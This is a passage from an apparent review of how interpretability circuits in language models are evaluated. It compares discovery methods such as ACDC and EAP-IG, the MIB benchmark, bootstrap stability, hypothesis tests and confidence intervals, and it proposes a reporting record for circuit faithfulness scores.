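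The replication used subject-verb agreement in a single six-token format, varying only the frequency of the nouns, and produced another 75 circuits. The ratio was 94% to 99%, and only the 410M model had a significant own-band advantage, of 0.019. The circuits were largely interchangeable across these noun changes, unlike in the agreement-template results, where changing the sentence structure produced circuits with almost nothing in common.

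### The case for real differences

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, argue that at least some of the differences between circuits for different prompts are real. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They traced the signals that make attention heads attend to particular tokens, rather than ablating edges, which let them run the model only once per prompt. The single-prompt circuits formed families that depended on the template, so they suggest studying circuits for templates instead of tasks.

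Their method doesn't prune edges one at a time, so the example with interchangeable edges A and B doesn't explain their result. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that they didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another.

The two papers also interpret one finding differently. Franco and colleagues found that the same head can respond to quite different signals in different templates while still doing its usual job, such as copying the remaining name. They treat this as a difference in mechanism, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares it to its own result, in which different structures carry out the same function. Both readings are reasonable because they use "mechanism" at different levels of detail. The templates may share a mechanism if the word means the steps of an algorithm, but not if it includes how each head recognizes its input.

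The evidence so far suggests that changing a prompt's words affects circuits differently from changing its structure. Varying word frequency changed many edges but had little effect on what the circuits could do. Changing name order, the number of people in a sentence or the position of the subject can change what the model has to compute, and circuits often transfer badly across those changes. Low overlap between two circuits isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to test each circuit on the other's prompts. These tests have to be done at the level of edges, because keeping whole components can hide missing connections.

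### Which discovery method is best?

The ranking of discovery methods changes too. EAP-IG has the best average performance in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG did far worse than ACDC in all five models when both methods kept the same number of edges.

| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit |
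| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 (1.5 times the size) |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times) |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5 times) |

In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover about half or more.

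Circuit size probably explains part of the reversal. The benchmark's summary scores depend mostly on large circuits, so a method that fails at 3% of the edges but works well at 20% can still score very well. The copying study compared the methods at only one circuit size per model, and the researchers chose that size to suit ACDC.

The copying study's final test also favours ACDC, because both use resample ablation and take the whole vocabulary into account.

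Some of EAP-IG's poor result may come from the broken paths mentioned earlier rather than from its edge scores. Méloux et al. and Wu et al. both used EAP-IG with a selection procedure that builds connected circuits, which might have helped here.

Even within the benchmark, the order depends on whether the summary is CPR or CMD. The tasks and models also differ between the two studies. The copying study used random words in Pythia models, while the benchmark includes tasks such as IOI and multiple-choice questions in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models. We therefore can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the evaluation methods and how much from the tasks and models.

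## What would a paper have to report for its score to be comparable?

Reversals like EAP-IG's are hard to explain when two tests differ in almost every respect. Researchers could avoid this problem by all running the same test. They could also describe their own tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, or measure how much their scores change with different prompts and settings.

### A shared test

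MIB, the benchmark Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes the tasks, the models, the corrupt prompt for each clean prompt, the metric and the way of counting edges, so only the method for finding circuits varies.

| Task | Example | Models | Hidden test prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | "… John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
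| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 50 |
| Easy science questions | school-level, four options | Gemma, Llama | 1,188 |
| Hard science questions | school-level, four options | Llama | 586 |

Researchers use a training set to find circuits and check their progress on a public test set. They then upload the circuits to a website, which scores them on hidden prompts. For IOI, the hidden prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

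The replacement activations come from the corrupt prompt. The metric is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the corrupt prompt. CPR and CMD summarize the normalized scores.

EAP-IG did best on average on both summaries, though plain EAP and UGS were close on CMD. Ablating each edge in turn gave inconsistent results, even though it measures effects instead of estimating them. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. Also, the effects of ablating single edges don't always predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

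In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which was based on this benchmark, Arad and colleagues received eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores from several existing methods, which gave the highest CPRs. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, which gave some of the lowest CMDs. The third team's method scored whole paths through the model. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, so good results on GPT-2 small, the most-studied model, may not carry over to other models.

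Many of the top scores are very close. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best entries had a CMD of 0.02 and EAP-IG had 0.03. The results tables give no confidence intervals, and the multiple-choice task has only 50 hidden prompts. If scores on single prompts had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the standard error of an average over 50 prompts would be 0.04. A difference of 0.01 between two methods would then be very little evidence that one was better, although scoring both on the same prompts would remove some of the noise.

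### What a shared test leaves out

A method can do well on the benchmark partly because its search resembles the test. EAP can estimate edge effects for different replacement values, and Mueller and colleagues tried three. They also trained a small model to do IOI with a known circuit, which let them check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the known circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it.

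| Replacement value in the search | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Constants trained to do little damage | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Searching with corrupt prompts gives the lowest (best) CMD in all three cases. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses corrupt prompts. But it gives the lowest (worst) AUROC, which involves no ablation test. These results suggest that some of the advantage on CMD comes from using corrupt prompts in both search and test, though differences of 0.04 or 0.05 in one small model don't prove that searching with means finds better edges.

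The shared test also can't show whether a circuit would remain faithful under mean ablation, a different corrupt prompt, KL divergence or a new sentence structure. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the corrupt prompt, defines the task. They included some less-studied tasks because they worried that researchers would otherwise keep improving their methods on the same narrow sets of prompts.

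The benchmark also does not suit every paper. CPR and CMD need circuits of many sizes, so they compare search methods. The 26-head IOI circuit would supply only one point on the curve. A researcher studying a new task would have to write new corrupt prompts, and the resulting scores would not be comparable with the benchmark's.

### Describing the test in full

Miller and colleagues don't propose one correct method, but they recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and think about which task they expect the circuit to perform. Their software library, AutoCircuit, includes several kinds of ablation so that others can repeat a test with different settings. They also warn that comparing a new circuit with a published "ground truth" can mislead if the published circuit was found with a different ablation.

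Small omissions in a description can make scores hard to compare. The CircuitKIT paper by Seth and colleagues reports two sets of scores for what looks like the same experiment, which uses EAP-IG to find a circuit of whole components for IOI in GPT-2 small. In the main results, the circuit scores 1.00 when corrupt activations replace the rest of the model and 0.70 when zeros do. In a sample of the software's output, the corresponding scores are 0.97 and 0.33. The sample circuit has 46 components, while the main experiments keep 70% of the model's components, which would be about 109. Circuit size may therefore explain most of the difference, but the sample run used default settings, so the number of prompts or the replacement value could also have differed.

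A paper would have to list the exact components of the circuit it scores, even if the circuit is well known. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads. Seth and colleagues compare their results with 15 "canonical" IOI heads, a 2026 paper on confidence intervals calls a set of 13 heads the full circuit, and another 2026 paper says the original study patched 10. Some of these may be deliberate subsets, but a reader who sees only "the IOI circuit" can't tell which heads were scored.

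Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that have to hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the measurement. They argue that a faithfulness score measures what happened when researchers intervened, but doesn't explain why that result supports the proposed mechanism. For instance, inserting activations might switch on a route through the model that it doesn't normally use, so the output would change as predicted even though the explanation was wrong.

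In a review of ten interpretability papers, including the IOI and ACDC papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any. In five, the researchers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating that measure from the assumptions behind the claim.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. A follow-up audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this adds little because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and were unlikely to find a section in the main text that way.

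Lin and Liu propose that authors who make causal claims should:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or at least explain what would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For IOI, Lin and Liu list the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The list is useful, but they are too hard on the original study. They say they found no test in it that could have counted against its claims, even though Wang and colleagues' completeness test bears directly on whether the circuit leaves out important routes, and the circuit did badly on that test in the worst cases. They also fault the IOI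 paper for not addressing a concern about parallel routes that, by their own account, other researchers raised a year later.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the community to develop reporting guidelines gradually. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and turn the lessons into guidelines that others can revise. They base this partly on MIAME, a list of the minimum information biologists should report about experiments that measure gene activity. They don't propose an equivalent list for circuits, and they warn against treating any checklist as proof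 of quality.

If papers fully report how they tested their circuits, a reader can tell when two scores came from different tests but still can't convert one score into the other. Comparing the circuits requires running both through the same test, which is much easier if the circuits have been published as files.

### Would the same search find the same circuit again?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report how much a circuit changes when researchers resample the data. They would rerun the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and average the results. They tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and say that the field needs to discuss the threshold further. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

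Their own average under bootstrapping was 0.561, well below this threshold, partly because an edge's effect varies between prompts. When they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. An average over many prompts can still be reliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error over 1,000 independent prompts is about 3% of the mean. But circuits can change a lot even then if many edges have scores close to the cutoff.

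A fixed threshold also doesn't account for circuit size. Seth and colleagues measured stability for 12 combinations of model and task and got average indices from 0.80 to 0.92, all of which would pass. But each average came from only three searches, and the circuits kept 70% of the model's components. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54, so 0.8 would be much stronger evidence of stability for circuits that keep only a few percent of the components.

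Reporting the index expected by chance would therefore help as well. For circuits that keep most of the model, researchers could also compare the components the circuits leave out. If two circuits each keep 70% of the components and their index is 0.80, the index for the components they leave out is only 0.59.

A stable circuit can still be a bad one. The bootstrap also doesn't apply directly to circuits that people found by hand, because it would require repeating months of human judgement 100 times.

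### Hypothesis tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops five tests for a finished circuit. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it. The paper applies the tests to six circuits, mainly using edge-level ablation with corrupt prompts.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for the IOI circuit |
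| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given circuit edge matters more than removing most randomly added edges | rejected for at least one edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | rejected, even for random circuits with 90% of the model's edges |
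| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating at most 90% of random circuits | rejected, for random circuits drawn from outside it |

Rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit in the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality, but in its favor in the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity. By these tests, the IOI circuit isn't equivalent to the model and contains some unnecessary edges, but it is much better than a random selection. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

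The independence test is a permutation test. It measures how strongly the ablated model's scores are related to the full model's across prompts, then repeats the measurement many times with one set of scores shuffled. If the real relationship is stronger than almost all the shuffled ones, the ablated model has kept some information about the task.

A faithfulness score of 80% means little if most random circuits of the same size also get 80%. The sufficiency test checks for this by counting how many of 100 random circuits are less faithful than the proposed one. If the true proportion were 90%, a count of 96 or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so 96 is enough to reject that hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

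The equivalence test is easy to misread because it ignores the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail because it would never outscore the model, while one that was 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass because the sample is too small to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

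The test results also depend on the type of ablation. With corrupt prompts, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit alone did more damage than ablating the entire model, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much an average score might change with a different sample of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives several ways to calculate one for scores between 0 and 1. In the simplest, the true average lies within a distance r of the observed one with probability of at least 1 − δ:

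r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of independent tests. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, r is 0.030. The formula holds however the scores are distributed, but the researcher must choose n in advance. If they instead check the result every 100 prompts and stop when it looks good, they have many chances to get a good result by luck, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

A confidence sequence fixes this by giving an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true average. Researchers can stop testing whenever they like. The simple version splits the 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the interval at 2,000 tests to ±0.070.

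Asiaee also uses a version based on betting. It assigns each possible value of the true average an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the scores will come out higher or lower than that value predicts. If the value is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method rules out any value whose gambler reaches $20. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary little. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, this gave an interval of about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests.

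In that experiment, a set of 13 heads had an average score of 0.972. The betting method needed 102 tests to show that the true average was at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875. Asiaee computes these scores by restoring clean activations in a corrupt run and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, so they aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%. Clipping also hides any scores above 1.

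Three heads that copy names to the output scored 0.964, almost as high as all 13 together. This is probably because their clean activations already contain the answer, so restoring them doesn't test how the model computed it. The interval is valid for the average of this score, but Asiaee says it can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

Sampling error is probably a minor problem for the published IOI score, because Wang and colleagues used 100,000 prompts. If the circuit's logit difference had a standard deviation of 2 between prompts (again an invented figure), the standard error would be about 0.006, or 0.2% of the full model's average logit difference. The choice between mean and resample ablation affects the score far more.

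The 15 templates are a bigger source of uncertainty. Drawing more names doesn't show how the circuit would perform on a 16th template. If average scores varied between templates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error over 15 templates would be 2.6 points, however many prompts each template produced. Researchers who want to generalize to new templates should therefore resample whole templates, not just prompts.

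### A reporting record

The record below combines these proposals with the evidence in earlier sections and is not an adopted standard. It includes the IOI circuit's 87% as an example. The third column lists what the published score doesn't cover, even where later studies have filled the gap.

| What to report | The published IOI score | What is missing | Needed to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model and full list of circuit parts | GPT-2 small, 26 heads | – | reproduce |
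| Prompt sets, their sizes and formats | 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, in two name orders | a score for each name order | reproduce |
| Units and level of the test | whole heads, with all MLP blocks left working | a test of the connections between heads | reproduce, support a claim |
| Token positions | each head only at its listed positions | – | reproduce |
| Starting run and what is replaced | clean run, all heads outside the circuit | – | reproduce |
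| Replacement value and its source | mean over about seven ABC prompts per template | the effect of averaging over more prompts | reproduce |
| Output metric | logit difference between the two names | a metric that covers other tokens | reproduce |
| Zero point | no preference between the names | the empty circuit's result | reproduce |
| Order of averaging | averages first, then divides | – | reproduce |
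| Circuit size | 1.1% of head-position pairs | size as a share of edges | compare |
| Spread across prompts | – | percentiles and worst cases | compare, support a claim |
| Held-out templates | – | scores on new sentence structures | support a claim |
| Small grid of alternative tests | – | other replacement values and levels | compare, support a claim |

To reproduce a number, another researcher needs every row marked "reproduce". The original IOI study reports these details well, which is one reason others have been able to examine the circuit so closely.

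Two scores are comparable only if the same rows match, apart from the circuits themselves. Readers also need the circuit sizes and the spread of the scores, because a small difference in averages may not be meaningful. If the circuits came from an automatic search, readers need a measure of stability across runs to tell whether the difference comes from the methods or from chance.

A paper that makes a claim about mechanism has to report a test that matches the claim. A claim about connections needs an edge-level score, and a claim about an algorithm that should work for any sentence needs a score on held-out templates. The paper should also state the assumptions that link its score to the mechanism, as Lin and Liu ask.

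Researchers can make several of these fields much less important by saving the logits from the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit. Anyone with those logits can calculate a different metric, zero point or average without running the model again. For 1,000 prompts and GPT-2's vocabulary, the three sets take up about 600 megabytes.

### Which alternatives belong in the grid?

Changing one setting at a time can miss important combinations. In the docstring circuit, for example, the effect of testing edges instead of heads depended on the replacement values. A useful minimum would be to test both levels with both replacement values, which makes four tests:

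| | Mean over corrupt prompts | Matched corrupt prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole components | test 1 | test 2 |
| Single edges | test 3 | test 4 |

Researchers can calculate logit difference, KL divergence and answer agreement from the same four sets of outputs. They should choose the grid before seeing the results and report all of it, so that they can't pick only the most flattering number. If the claim covers more than one sentence structure, they can repeat the grid on held-out templates.

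Miller and colleagues have in effect already filled in this grid for the IOI circuit. A paper that reported their range of scores alongside the 87% would have shown readers much more clearly how much the score depends on the test.

### How much would this cost?

Testing a finished circuit takes much less compute than finding one. With 1,000 prompts, the grid takes 4,000 runs with the circuit, plus a few thousand runs for the full model, the corrupt prompts and the empty circuits. Finding a circuit by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in turn takes more than 3 million runs, even with only 100 prompts. Edge-level runs are slower and harder to program than ordinary ones, but existing libraries support them.

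Measuring stability can take much longer. Seth and colleagues list the time each method took to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and run two tests on it. EAP-IG took 87 seconds and ACDC took 3,322, so 100 repeats would take about two and a half hours with EAP-IG and almost four days with ACDC. On a model with billions of parameters, 100 ACDC searches may be impractical for many researchers.

Bootstrapping takes less compute for methods like EAP-IG, which average each edge's score over prompts. Researchers can save the scores for single prompts and resample those, so each bootstrap requires only a new average and a new selection of edges. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, the scores would take up about 130 megabytes. This doesn't work for ACDC, because whether ACDC deletes an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted. ACDC users could run fewer repeats and report how many they ran.

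### Can one record suit every claim?

The main objection to a single protocol is that the ablation partly determines the task, as Miller and colleagues point out. If every paper had to use the same corrupt prompts and metric, some researchers would get precise scores for something other than what they set out to study.

The record avoids most of this problem because papers can describe their tests in the same way without running the same test. But it doesn't make their scores comparable by itself. One compromise is that a paper on a task in MIB could report both a score under the benchmark's settings and a score from a test that suits its own claim. If the two disagree, the authors can explain what information each test removes and why their claim covers one test and not the other.

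Some comparisons would still be impossible, such as converting a score for completing names into a score for arithmetic. Authors might also fill in the record mechanically. Lin and Liu raise this objection to their own proposal, and suggest that reviewers should learn to distinguish real tests of assumptions from standard phrases. The grid is harder to fake than a paragraph about limitations because it requires numbers that could turn out badly.
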